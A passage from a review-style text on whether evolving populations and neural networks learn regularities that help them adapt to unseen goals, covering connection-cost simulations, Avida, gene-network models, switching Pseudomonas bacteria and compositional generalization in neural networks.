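If a penalty on connections can remove useless ones, it might make networks adaptable even when the goal has never changed. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested this with small neural networks in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Each network received eight pixels as input and had to report whether a certain kind of object appeared on both the left and the right half, a goal they called L-AND-R.

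Half of the populations evolved for performance alone. In the others, selection also favored a low connection cost, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected only a quarter of the selection decisions. Each population had 1,000 networks and evolved for 25,000 generations under the constant goal.

Of the best networks evolved with the cost, 56 percent handled the left and right inputs in separate modules, compared with none of those selected for performance alone. The networks evolved with the cost also had a higher median share of correct answers, 100 percent against 98 percent.

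Clune and colleagues then took 50 perfect networks from each group and changed the goal to L-OR-R, which requires detecting whether an object appears on either side. They also ran the experiment in reverse.

| Change of goal | Median generations, with connection cost | Median generations, performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| L-AND-R to L-OR-R | 3 | 65 |
| L-OR-R to L-AND-R | 12 | 222.5 |

A modular network needs only a small change to switch between AND and OR. Suppose its last node receives one signal from the left module and one from the right, each +1 if there is an object and −1 if not. The node adds the signals to its threshold value and outputs yes if the total is at least zero. A threshold value of −1 gives AND, and a value of 0 gives OR. At the mutation rate in these simulations, about 20 of 1,000 offspring would have this one-step change in the first generation. A network that mixes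 left and right inputs from the start has no single place where this change can be made.

This is clear evidence that networks can adapt quickly to an unseen goal without a history of changing goals. It is weaker evidence about how far the ability extends, since both halves of the task stayed the same. The connection cost also still applied after the goal changed, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the networks' history from the effect of the cost during adaptation.

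*The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) used goals that required more rewiring. The main goal applied AND to four pairs of inputs, joined the results in pairs with XOR, and joined those two results with AND. One test replaced both XORs with EQ, and another replaced the first four ANDs with OR. A third began with a different goal and changed most of its parts. In each test, 30 perfect networks from each group went through 30 runs, and those that had evolved with a connection cost adapted significantly faster.

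The networks evolved with a penalty for connections were both modular and hierarchical, meaning that their larger modules were made of smaller ones. To separate the two properties, Mengistu and colleagues kept the penalty but also selected against modularity. The resulting networks scored as low on modularity as those selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical and still adapted faster.

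Modularity therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Hierarchy may explain the rest, but Mengistu and colleagues point out that networks evolved with a connection cost also have few connections, which alone might account for some or even all of the benefit because evolution has fewer to adjust.

These results seem to contradict the experiment in which Parter and colleagues penalized extra gates under a fixed goal and the circuits lost their facilitated variation. The results likely differ because the two penalties favor different structures. The smallest logic circuits for such goals are not modular, so a penalty on gates moves the population away from modular designs. Clune and colleagues, however, found that the networks that performed perfectly with the lowest connection cost were highly modular. Penalizing complexity helps a population generalize when simple solutions share the structure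 of future goals, but can hurt generalization otherwise.

It is uncertain how often this applies in nature. Clune and colleagues cite good evidence that nervous systems keep their wiring short. They consider connection costs plausible in gene regulation, partly because extra regulation takes time and material, but say this needs further study.

### Whether selection alone limits complexity

In these experiments, an explicit penalty on connections keeps the networks simple. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) argues that selection can prevent overfitting without one.

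In their model, each type of organism follows a fixed rule that turns an environmental cue, such as temperature, into a phenotype. A rule's complexity is its number of adjustable parameters, from one to nine in the main simulations. The environment has an ideal rule with its own complexity. In every generation, all types receive the same random cue, and the types whose responses are closest to the ideal, apart from some noise, increase their share of the population. The model has no mutations and no penalty for complex rules.

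The best type in any one generation usually came from the most complex class, but over 1,000 generations the class whose complexity matched the environment's typically took over. The best types in a complex class had often fitted the noise or one particular cue, and they did much worse in the next generation.

Rappeport and Nitzan describe this with the Occam factor, which they take from learning theory. The name refers to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The growth of a whole class in one generation is

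class fitness = fitness of its best type × Occam factor

The Occam factor is the best type's share of its class before selection, divided by its share afterward. Imagine two classes, each with ten equally common types:

| Class | Best type's fitness | Fitness of the other nine | Best type's share before and after | Occam factor | Class fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10%, then 36% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
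| Simple | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10%, then 15% | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The complex class has the best type but grows more slowly, because most of its types do badly. If the same type stayed best until it dominated the class, the Occam factor would rise close to 1 and the class's growth would catch up. In a class that is too complex, a different type is best in almost every generation, so the factor stays low.

Class fitness is the average fitness of the types in the class, so the Occam factor is a way of accounting for slow growth and not an additional force of selection. Classes that were too simple lost instead because none of their types could follow the ideal rule closely.

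When Rappeport and Nitzan replaced the ideal rule with a new random one every 50 generations, simpler classes took over because the best types in complex classes did not have enough time to spread. The successive ideal rules had only their complexity in common, so this result does not show that changing goals favor simple networks in general. The setup most resembles Parter and colleagues' randomly chosen goals, from which circuits rarely learned anything useful.

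In the model, selection among existing types can favor intermediate complexity without an explicit penalty on complexity. The match was close for rules that respond in proportion to the cue, but small neural networks followed only the general trend. The model starts with all its variation in place, so the result is only a prediction for lineages that gain and lose connections by mutation. Rappeport and Nitzan also did not test adaptation to unseen goals with familiar parts.

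### The argument from double descent

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that larger regulatory networks should generalize better, even when they have far more parameters than they need to fit the past.

The argument rests on double descent, a pattern observed in machine learning in how a model's error on new data changes with its size. The error first falls as the model gains enough parameters to capture the regularity. It then rises as the model begins to fit noise, and peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. The error falls again as parameters are added beyond that point.

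At the threshold, essentially one setting of the parameters fits all the data, and the noise has distorted it. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways. According to Frank, training tends to find the smooth, simple solutions among them, partly because these occupy larger regions of the space of possible settings. Spare parameters also help separate the regularity from the noise. Finally, a larger model spreads its errors over many small mismatches, while a model near the threshold concentrates them in its response to conditions that hardly varied in the past.

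Frank treats regulatory connections as parameters, past environments as training data, and new environments as test data. Under this analogy, yeast should generalize more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single-celled ones, because their regulatory networks are larger. Old regulatory circuits should also generalize more than recent ones, since double descent can also occur over time as a large model continues to learn. The article contains no new data or simulations to test these predictions.

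Double descent, on which they rely, is also less general than the argument requires. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it depends on measuring a model's complexity by its number of parameters, which may be a poor measure. It is not expected under some common practices, such as stopping training early, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* adds that the peak in test error depends strongly on noise in the data, the training method, and the model's built-in biases.

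*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that double descent also occurs in a linear model, and attributes the second fall in error to a decrease in the effective number of dimensions that the solution uses. On this view, large models generalize because training leads them to simple solutions. Frank's prediction therefore holds only if mutation and selection also favor simple solutions. There is some reason to expect this, because populations tend to move toward the robust center of a neutral network, but robust solutions do not necessarily suit new goals.

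The two theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rappeport and Nitzan's main simulations compared rules with at most nine parameters over 1,000 random cues, so the number of parameters stayed far below the amount of data in a full run. These simulations cannot show whether error would fall a second time in far larger networks.

Both theories also concern how well an existing rule responds to new inputs, whereas Parter and colleagues asked how quickly a population can evolve a different rule when the goal changes. A large network might respond well to new inputs and still need many mutations to reach a new goal.

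The gene-network model gives one reason to doubt that size alone is enough. Its 256 connections far outnumber the 48 trait values in the three past goals, yet it overfitted without a cost or noise. Its test error fell and then rose, and Kouvaris and colleagues report no second fall within 9 million generations. They did not vary the network's size, but the Hebbian approximation indicates that increasing each module from four traits to eight would still leave the missing pattern without net support. The network would have four times as many connections, but a gene in that pattern would receive 24 units of support from its own module and 24 units of opposition from the others.

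## Does the effect appear in other simulated organisms and in living ones?

In several other simulations and one experiment with bacteria, populations evolved to readapt quickly when past goals returned. There is much less evidence about unseen goals built from familiar parts. Most researchers alternated between two goals and tested populations on the same two. Those who used new goals mostly chose ones with no particular connection to earlier goals.

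### One gene that switches a whole network

Crombach and Hogeweg (2008), in *Evolution of Evolvability in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated populations of about 6,750 individuals, each with a network of 20 kinds of gene that are either on or off. Mutations can duplicate or delete genes and the binding sites through which genes affect each other. The goal switched at random times between two patterns of gene activity that differ in nine genes, on average every 3,300 time steps, or roughly 330 lifetimes. Individuals could not sense which pattern was the current goal, so a lineage could adapt to a switch only by mutating.

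Populations eventually switched between goals about ten times faster than at the start of a run. In 11 of 15 runs, they did so mainly through one gene at a time. Crombach and Hogeweg call this gene an evolutionary sensor, although it does not sense anything. Duplicating or deleting it moves the whole network from one goal to the other. In one lineage, deleting one of a gene's two copies weakened the repression of a second gene. The second gene became active and switched others on or off, and within four steps all nine genes had changed.

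The sensors were mostly genes that have to be on under both goals, probably because the model counts a gene as on if any copy is on. A lineage can therefore go from one copy to two and back without losing that part of the pattern, while the change in copy number affects the rest of the network. The sensors work much like the genetic triggers in Parter and colleagues' circuits. The same goals kept returning in both cases, so the tenfold gain is memory of earlier goals. In populations two-thirds as large, the ability appeared but never lasted more than a few changes of goal.

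Evolving under alternating goals does not always produce even a memory of those goals. *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells* (2017) describes simulated cells that had to keep their internal resources stable while the environment alternated every 1,000 generations. Over 14,000 generations, 52 percent of the populations in one set of runs and 75 percent in another failed at least once to readapt before the next change. Populations that had readapted to one change readapted to the next 93 percent of the time, compared with only 55 percent for those that had failed.

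### Two routes to adaptability in self-copying programs

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) tested memory and adaptation to new goals in the same organisms. They used Avida, a virtual world of computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Each program's genome is a sequence of 100 instructions, and copying errors change some of them. A program that performs certain logic tasks receives more processing time, so it copies itself sooner.

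The environment had two states. State A rewarded three tasks and penalized three others, and state B did the reverse. Some populations stayed in one state, while others alternated between the two every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. In another regime, the set of rewarded tasks was redrawn at random from the 64 possible sets about every 30 generations. Each regime had 20 populations of up to 22,500 programs, which evolved for about 30,000 generations.

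Kumawat and colleagues then took the most common program from each population and made every version of it with one or two changed instructions, more than three million in all. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite state.

| Environment during evolution | Median number of mutants adapted to the opposite state |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Random rewards, about every 30 generations | 16 |
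| A and B, about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B, about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

In the 30-generation regime, about 1.5 percent of the mutants met the other goal exactly. These populations also adapted faster. Along the line of descent that survived to the end, the median delay after a switch was 3 time units, or about a third of a generation, compared with 19 time units in the 300-generation regime. The 30-generation populations kept their advantage when Kumawat and colleagues tested them under other switching rates.

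The mutants also reflected which tasks the environment had rewarded together. For two tasks, x and y, let P(x,y) be the share of mutants that perform both, and p(x) and p(y) the shares that perform each one. The measure of association is

NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log₂ P(x,y)

The measure is 0 if the tasks occur independently, 1 if they always occur together, and negative if they occur together less often than chance predicts. If 10 percent of mutants perform x, 10 percent perform y and 5 percent perform both, it is about 0.54. After the states had alternated every 30 or 300 generations, the measure was positive for tasks from the same state and negative for tasks from opposite states.

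In a second set of runs, offspring inherited their parent's mutation rate with a small random change, so the rate could evolve. From a starting value of 0.001 per instruction, the median rate fell to 0.000007 in populations that stayed in state A. In the 30-generation regime, it fell only to 0.0009, about 125 times higher.

Kumawat and colleagues then tested the evolved programs on new goals by moving them into an environment that rewarded 127 tasks, none of which the earlier environments had rewarded, and letting them evolve for another 30,000 generations. Programs that had evolved at a fixed mutation rate did about equally well regardless of their history. When the mutation rate had also evolved, programs from the 30-generation regime acquired a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for programs from the 3-generation regime.

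Exchanging mutation rates between programs confirmed that the rates caused the differences between histories. The differences appeared when programs from the fixed-rate runs received the evolved rates, and disappeared when programs from the other runs all received a rate of 0.001.

### Why a higher mutation rate is not learning

A higher mutation rate contains no information about what past goals had in common. Suppose 100 mutations of a genome are equally likely, and one helps with a new goal while 40 do harm. A tenfold higher rate makes both the helpful and the harmful mutations ten times as frequent. Learning a regularity changes the genome so that, for instance, five of the 100 mutations help. This improves the ratio of helpful to harmful mutations, but only for goals that share the regularity.

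Results from the regime with random rewards support this distinction. Its environments followed no pattern, but its populations also evolved high mutation rates and acquired more new tasks than the ancestor. Parter and colleagues' circuits had a fixed mutation rate, so they could not adapt to new goals by evolving a higher one.

A high mutation rate also constantly produces harmful mutations. At 0.0009 errors per instruction, about 9 percent of copies of a 100-instruction genome contain at least one error. At the rate that evolved in state A, fewer than 0.1 percent do.

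The Avida results are consistent with those from the logic circuits, because the 127 tasks were not new combinations of familiar parts. A closer test would reward two tasks from state A and one from state B, but populations that had evolved only in those two states might do badly even on that. The states were exact opposites, so the rewards for the six tasks had never varied independently, and mutants tended to gain or lose all three tasks of a state together. As in the gene-network model of Kouvaris and colleagues, two past goals are too few to separate real modules from accidental ones.

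### How much depends on the pair of goals

Most such studies use a single pair of goals, so it is hard to know whether the results hold for other pairs. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) used 105 pairs in *The variability of evolvability*. Their organisms are rings of 22 cells, each containing the same gene network. The activity of one gene across all cells and steps of development forms a two-dimensional pattern, and fitness measures how closely this pattern matches a target.

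A cellular automaton generated the targets. It starts with a row of cells that are on (1) or off (0) and repeatedly applies a rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. These are two that Petak and colleagues used:

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
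|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under rule 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state under rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two targets in each pair followed the same rule from different starting rows, and the organism's development began from the current target's starting row. A network that had learned the rule could therefore produce both targets and any other pattern the rule generates.

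Populations of 1,000 evolved for 10,000 generations while the goal alternated between two targets every 300 generations. They usually reached a higher average fitness and were more robust to mutation than populations that had only one of the two targets. But alternation had no general effect on the best fitness they reached, raising it for some pairs of targets and lowering it for others.

Petak and colleagues found that the population's position at the moment of change predicted the effect on the best fitness better than the targets' difficulty, their overlap or the number of cells that were on, none of which explained it. They took the best network at the end of the first period, mutated it, and scored the mutants on the next target. Under rule 54, where alternation helped, many mutants scored better on the next target than their parent. Under rule 122, where it hurt, nearly all mutations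 left fitness unchanged, so there were almost no fitness differences for selection to act on. Across the 15 pairs they studied in detail, excluding two outliers, the spread of the mutants' scores explained about half of the variation in how much alternation helped.

Random disturbance raised fitness more reliably than alternating goals did. When Petak and colleagues kept the target constant but added a burst of random mutations every 300 generations, fitness rose more than it did without the bursts in 13 of 15 cases. Alternating goals can therefore leave a population worse off than random disturbance would.

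The populations also differed in how they coped with change. Under rules 30 and 54, a growing share of offspring were fitter than their parents just after each switch, which is memory through mutation, as in Avida. Under rules 50 and 70, populations consistently evolved plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes under different conditions. Their networks produced both targets without mutating, by responding to the starting row.

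Some of these plastic networks also produced the correct pattern from starting rows that none of their ancestors had encountered, which suggests that they approximated the rule itself. Among the results from these other systems, this is the closest to an example of learning a regularity, but it concerns how networks respond to new inputs rather than how fast they evolve toward new goals.

Rules 50 and 54 differ in only one of their eight outputs, but one led to a general solution and the other to two specialized solutions with a short mutational path between them. Both cases had shared structure, so shared structure alone is not enough to make a population learn the regularity.

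Plasticity can also change the effects of mutations. In another gene-network model, Draghi and Whitlock (2012) found that populations with evolved plasticity tended to produce more variation through mutation. But Petak and colleagues' plastic populations gained no advantage in adapting by mutation. After a switch, fewer of their offspring were fitter than their parents because the parents already did well.

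### Adapting faster to new goals of any kind

*Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* (Draghi and Wagner, 2008) used simple geometry to show how a population can become better at reaching new goals without a higher mutation rate. Its simulated organisms have two traits and two genes. Each gene is an arrow with a length and a direction, and the phenotype is the point reached by laying the arrows end to end. Mutations often change an arrow's length but rarely its direction. The optimum moved to a random point every 1,000 generations, for 1,000 periods.

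Populations tended to evolve arrows that were far from parallel. Suppose that the new optimum lies a distance d away, at a right angle to the first arrow. If the second arrow points that way, it only needs to grow by d. If the angle between the arrows is only 10 degrees, the second arrow has to grow by

d / sin 10° ≈ 5.8d

and the first has to shrink by about 5.7d to compensate. Nearly parallel arrows therefore require two large, coordinated changes instead of one. When the optimum never moved, the angles showed no trend.

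Widely separated arrows spread because populations kept them for longer. Mutants with less favorable angles seldom took over a population with widely separated arrows, while new mutants soon took over populations whose arrows were nearly parallel.

Almost every optimum in Draghi and Wagner's model was new, so the populations became better at reaching unseen goals. But arrows at right angles help populations reach optima in every direction, and optima drawn at random have no narrower pattern to learn. Draghi and Wagner also explored how nonrandom changes can favor modular variation, which is closer to the circuit experiment.

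Steiner (2012), in *Environmental Noise, Genetic Diversity and the Evolution of Evolvability and Robustness*, tested gene networks directly on random targets. Populations of 250 networks with ten genes each evolved for 36,000 generations. The target stayed the same for some populations and changed every generation for others, either to a random target or to one resembling the last. Steiner then filled new populations with copies of a single evolved network and measured how fast they approached randomly drawn targets over four generations.

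Only the networks from gradually changing environments adapted significantly faster than the networks the experiment started with. Those from randomly changing environments adapted at an intermediate speed that did not differ significantly from either group's. Populations in which more mutants developed normally tended to adapt faster, as selection had more variants to act on. Without recombination, no evolutionary history significantly sped up adaptation.

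Draghi and Wagner (2009), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Evolvability in a Gene Network Model*, likewise found that fluctuating selection can make gene networks better at adapting to new environments. These results are good evidence that a changing environment can make populations more adaptable in general, but not that populations learn in the stricter sense, because Steiner's random targets shared no designed structure with past ones.

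### Bacteria that switch back and forth

The best evidence from living organisms comes from *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025), which studied two types of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. CEL+ cells make large amounts of cellulose and form a mat on the surface of the liquid they grow in. CEL− cells make no cellulose and colonize the mat. The mat gives CEL− mutants a place to grow, while CEL− cells use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favors CEL+ mutants, which can live at the surface.

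Each round of the experiment began with a single colony of one type. The lineage then had three or six days of growth to produce cells of the other type through new mutation, and Barnett and colleagues used one colony of those cells to start the next round. If a lineage failed to produce the other type, it died out and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. Barnett and colleagues ran four groups of eight lineages and call each group a metapopulation.

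Two metapopulations lost genes for DNA repair, which raised the mutation rate throughout the genome 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. A general increase in mutation rate also evolved in Avida. A third metapopulation suffered a mass extinction at the 48th transition. The fourth evolved a fast switch in a single gene and passed 80 transitions without a higher mutation rate across the genome.

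This gene's protein breaks down a signaling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so a cell with a working gene is CEL− and one with a broken gene is CEL+. The ancestral gene contains the sequence GGTGCCCGGTG near its beginning, with GGTG appearing twice. The two strands of DNA sometimes separate there and rejoin out of alignment, so that one GGTG pairs with the partner of the other. The cell then copies the letters in between a second time, which adds an extra GGTGCCC. Biologists call this process slipped-strand mispairing.

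Cells read genes in groups of three letters. Seven extra letters shift every later group, so the cell can't make a working protein. Three extra copies of those seven letters add 21 letters, a multiple of three, so the gene works again.

| Extra copies of GGTGCCC | Extra letters | Later groups of three | Cell type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | In place | CEL− |
| 1 | 7 | Shifted | CEL+ |
| 2 | 14 | Shifted | CEL+ |
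| 3 | 21 | In place | CEL− |
| 4 | 28 | Shifted | CEL+ |

More copies give the strands more ways to mispair, so the switch becomes faster as the repeat grows. The rate of such mutations in this gene was about 450 times the ancestral rate with one extra copy, and more than 10,000 times with five, the most that evolved in the main experiment. As mutations in the repeat became common, the extinction rate fell from 26 to 10 percent per transition.

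The history of the switch shows how selection can build one without foresight. Before the repeat took over the switching, the gene had acquired 24 mutations that alternately disabled and restored it. Each spread because it produced the cell type needed at the time. Some restored the gene's function by increasing its transcription, which eventually rose 30-fold. More transcription also makes slippage more likely, and the rate of slippage had tripled before the final lineages gained their first extra copy of the repeat.

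The switch resembles the genetic triggers in Parter and colleagues' circuits, except that the triggers mutate no faster than the rest of the genome. The switch is a form of memory, because the same two states kept returning. Barnett and colleagues traced its history mutation by mutation, which is strong evidence that it can evolve, but it evolved in only one of four metapopulations. They acknowledge that their strict selection among lineages was contrived. Such conditions are probably uncommon in nature, though bacteria that must evade a host's immune system may face something similar.

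### Faster switching and extra mutations

Barnett and colleagues also changed the rate of switching. They started 32 lineages from a CEL+ cell with one extra copy of the repeat, reduced the population size 30-fold, and required a change of type every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first change by losing the extra copy, and all of those died out at the next change. Lineages that added copies survived. After ten changes, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

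This shows that the switch can quickly evolve to suit a new schedule. But the two goals were the same as before, so the experiment tests memory under harder conditions, not generalization. All 32 lineages also began with the repeat, so the experiment does not show how lineages without it would have coped.

Another result comes closer to showing an advantage beyond the two familiar states. When CEL+ cells became CEL− through a change in the repeat, 21 percent of the transitions included another mutation, compared with 6 percent of transitions through other changes. Some of these extra mutations were beneficial, and in one lineage two of them together raised the fitness of CEL+ cells by about 40 percent. Barnett and colleagues explain that a lineage that switches early has more time to adapt to other features of its surroundings. This could help in many environments, including those that have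 nothing in common with past ones.

Disease-causing bacteria have many genes with similar switches, known as contingency loci. If k genes switch independently between two states, a lineage can reach 2ᵏ combinations, or 1,024 with ten genes. Each switch could evolve through repeated exposure to its own two conditions, even if the lineage had never met most of the combinations. Barnett and colleagues suggest that this could help bacteria in new situations, but their experiment had only one such switch, so it did not test the idea. If they are right, bacteria could generalize to new combinations of conditions, with each switch acting as a separate memory.

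### The missing experiment

None of the experiments on bacteria and proteins described so far gave a population an unseen goal built from parts of several past goals. An extension of the bacterial experiment could do so by selecting on two traits at once, such as cellulose production and swimming. These traits would suit this test because the gene *fleQ* helps regulate both, so at first some mutations would probably change them together. The bacteria would then have to evolve separate control of the two traits, as the circuits evolved separate modules.

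The goal in the final test would be cells that neither make cellulose nor swim. Three groups of cells with different histories would all start the test making cellulose and not swimming.

| History | Past goals | Expected result if separate variation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Traits vary separately | Cellulose and swimming; swimming only; cellulose only | Fast, because a mutation can stop cellulose production without affecting swimming |
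| Traits vary together | Cellulose only; swimming only | Slower, because the usual mutation also restores swimming |
| Constant | Cellulose only | Slower, because no switch has evolved |

The second group is an important control because it has experienced both states of each trait. If it adapted as fast as the first group, memory of each state would be enough to explain the result. Each group should also face an unrelated challenge, such as an antibiotic, to detect any general increase in adaptability. Lineages with damaged DNA repair would need a working repair gene before the test, for the same reason that Kumawat and colleagues exchanged mutation rates.

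A harder version would keep the cellulose requirement but replace the swimming requirement with one that no ancestor had met, such as growth on an unfamiliar nutrient. This would correspond to a novel-module goal, for which separate memories would not be enough.

Such an experiment would be slow. Barnett and colleagues needed three years, and only one of their four metapopulations evolved a local switch, so a study that needs switches for two traits would require many more metapopulations. Researchers could save time by building both switches into the bacteria, but that would only test whether existing switches work in new combinations, not whether a history of changing goals produces them.

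## Does the structure of training tasks predict how neural networks handle new ones?

Neural networks allow a more direct test than bacteria. Researchers can build hundreds of tasks from the same parts, train a network on some of them and test it on the others. In these artificial task families, the choice of training tasks predicts fairly well whether a network gives correct answers on new combinations of the parts. There is much less evidence about how fast a network learns a new task, although learning speed is closer to what Parter and colleagues measured in circuits.

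Most of these networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how changing each connection strength would affect the error, then adjusts all the strengths slightly to reduce it.

### Three measures of generalization

If the input describes a new task, a trained network may give correct answers at once. It may also work out the task from a few solved examples in the input without changing its connections, which researchers call in-context learning. Otherwise, the question is how much more training it needs.

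| Measure | What changes when the new task appears | Nearest counterpart in evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers at once | Only the input | Plasticity |
| Learning from examples in the input | Only the input, which now contains solved examples | Plasticity guided by cues about the goal |
| Speed of retraining | The connection strengths | Generations needed to reach a new goal |

Only the speed of retraining is comparable to the evolutionary measure. Parter and colleagues' circuits received no information about the current goal, so a circuit that computed G1 kept computing G1 until a mutation changed it. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) make the same distinction for evolved robot controllers in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*. They call a controller robust if it works immediately in new conditions, and flexible if its descendants adapt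 within a few generations.

### Unseen combinations of familiar modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain networks without built-in modules on tasks that combine several modules. In their main task family, each module is a matrix of connection strengths, Θ. A task selects a few modules, gives each one a weight z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up. The correct answer for an input x is then

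answer = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. The trained network receives x and an encoding of the task's modules and weights. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5 and 99 percent of the combinations from training and tested the network on those.

There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32. A network that memorized every combination would need far more neurons in the second case. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a plain network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

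In the experiments, gradient descent often found a general solution. Accuracy on held-out combinations of modules rose with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed for good results grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the best networks' outputs accounted for all the variation in the correct answers when the input listed the modules directly or in words, and 97 percent when the input identified the task only through solved examples.

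Generalization failed when one module was missing from all the training tasks. It also worsened when the modules formed separate groups that never occurred together, or when a few modules were rare. A few unusually common modules did no harm, so the problem with rare modules was probably too little training on them rather than imbalance.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) suggests that the number of parts matters too. The robots followed commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. They trained on a third of the possible commands and then attempted the rest.

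| Vocabulary | Possible commands | Training commands | Training commands per verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 verbs, 6 adjectives, 5 nouns | 180 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 verbs, 5 adjectives, 3 nouns | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 verbs, 4 adjectives, 3 nouns | 48 | 16 | 4 |

Success on unseen commands was 85.1 percent with the largest vocabulary and 29 percent with the smallest. Success on the training commands stayed high with all three vocabularies, so testing only those commands would not have shown the difference. The share of commands used in training was constant, but robots with smaller vocabularies had fewer examples of each word, so the experiment does not separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of practice with each word.

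### When every module is familiar but the combination fails

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, explain why a network may fail on new combinations of modules when its training tasks split the modules into separate groups. In their example, there are six modules, and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. A network can learn all four pairs perfectly and still fail when modules 1 and 6 are combined, although it has practiced both.

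A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer comes from two hidden neurons with connection strengths a and b:

answer = ReLU(ax) + ReLU(bx)

Module 1 contributes the strengths (3, −1) and module 6 contributes (1, −3). Together they give (4, −4), so the correct output is 4 times the absolute value of x. Suppose the trained network stores modules 4, 5 and 6 with the two neurons in the opposite order. This makes no difference when it combines 4 with 5 or 5 with 6, because the order is consistent within the group and the output is a sum. But when it adds module 1 to the reversed module 6, the result is (0, 0), so the network outputs 0 for every input.

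Adding one training task that combines modules 3 and 4 solves the problem, because a network with inconsistent orders would get that task wrong. Schug and colleagues proved that a learner that fits its training tasks perfectly can then solve every combination, including those with more modules than any training task combined. The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof requires that every module occur in training, that chains of shared modules connect all the tasks, and that the learner have the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the system that generated the tasks.

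For circuits evolved under G1, G2 and G3, the goal (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) meets the theory's two conditions about tasks, because both EQs have occurred and all three past goals share the OR. The goal (x AND y) OR (w XOR z) does not, because AND never occurred, so the theory gives no reason to expect the circuits' advantage on novel modules. In the Avida study, states A and B had no rewarded task in common, so they formed separate groups.

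It is more surprising that Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks could not produce one pattern. Each of its module states had occurred under some past goal, and the three goals shared a module state, so the history met both conditions. The networks probably failed because they could also store accidental correlations between modules, which violated the condition on the learner.

Schug and colleagues found a similar weakness in hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the connection strengths of another network. Some spare capacity helped training, but with discrete tasks, the hypernetworks recovered the true modules less well when they had more than twice as many modules or more than eight times as many hidden neurons as necessary.

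Hypernetworks solved module combinations held out of training much better than ANIL and MAML, two common methods without built-in modules. They also did better in two grid worlds. In one, an agent's preferences for colored objects combined up to three of eight preference modules. In the other, a goal combined a maze, an object, an action and a target quadrant. When Schug and colleagues removed one quadrant from training, the hypernetworks lost more accuracy than ANIL and MAML, which suggests that the hypernetworks had relied on the modules. The hypernetworks also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had, although the theory predicts that a perfect learner would not.

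For each new task, the learner adjusted some task-specific values by gradient descent on a set of demonstrations. Schug and colleagues measured accuracy after this adjustment, not how many steps it took, so their experiments only partly match the evolutionary measure.

### Learning a new task from examples

In-context learning also depends on the training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict numbers. Each task had a hidden list of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples of inputs and answers and had to predict the next answer.

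The same problem with a single weight shows the difference between memory and generalization. Suppose that training included only the tasks y = x and y = 3x, and the new task is y = 5x. The input contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 5 and x = 2 with y = 10. A network that treats its training tasks as the only possibilities will choose the one that fits better, and predict with a weight of 3. Ridge regression, a standard method that considers every possible weight, gives

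weight = (1 × 5 + 2 × 10) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 4.76

where 0.25 is the variance of the noise in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

Like the first method, transformers trained on few tasks did well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions approached those of ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below it, more data on the same tasks made the networks rely more on memory, while above it, more data brought them closer to ridge regression.

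Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large connection strengths, lowered the number of tasks needed, while adding layers or making them wider raised it. These results agree with the gene-network results on connection costs and are evidence against the idea that larger networks always generalize more easily from the same experience.

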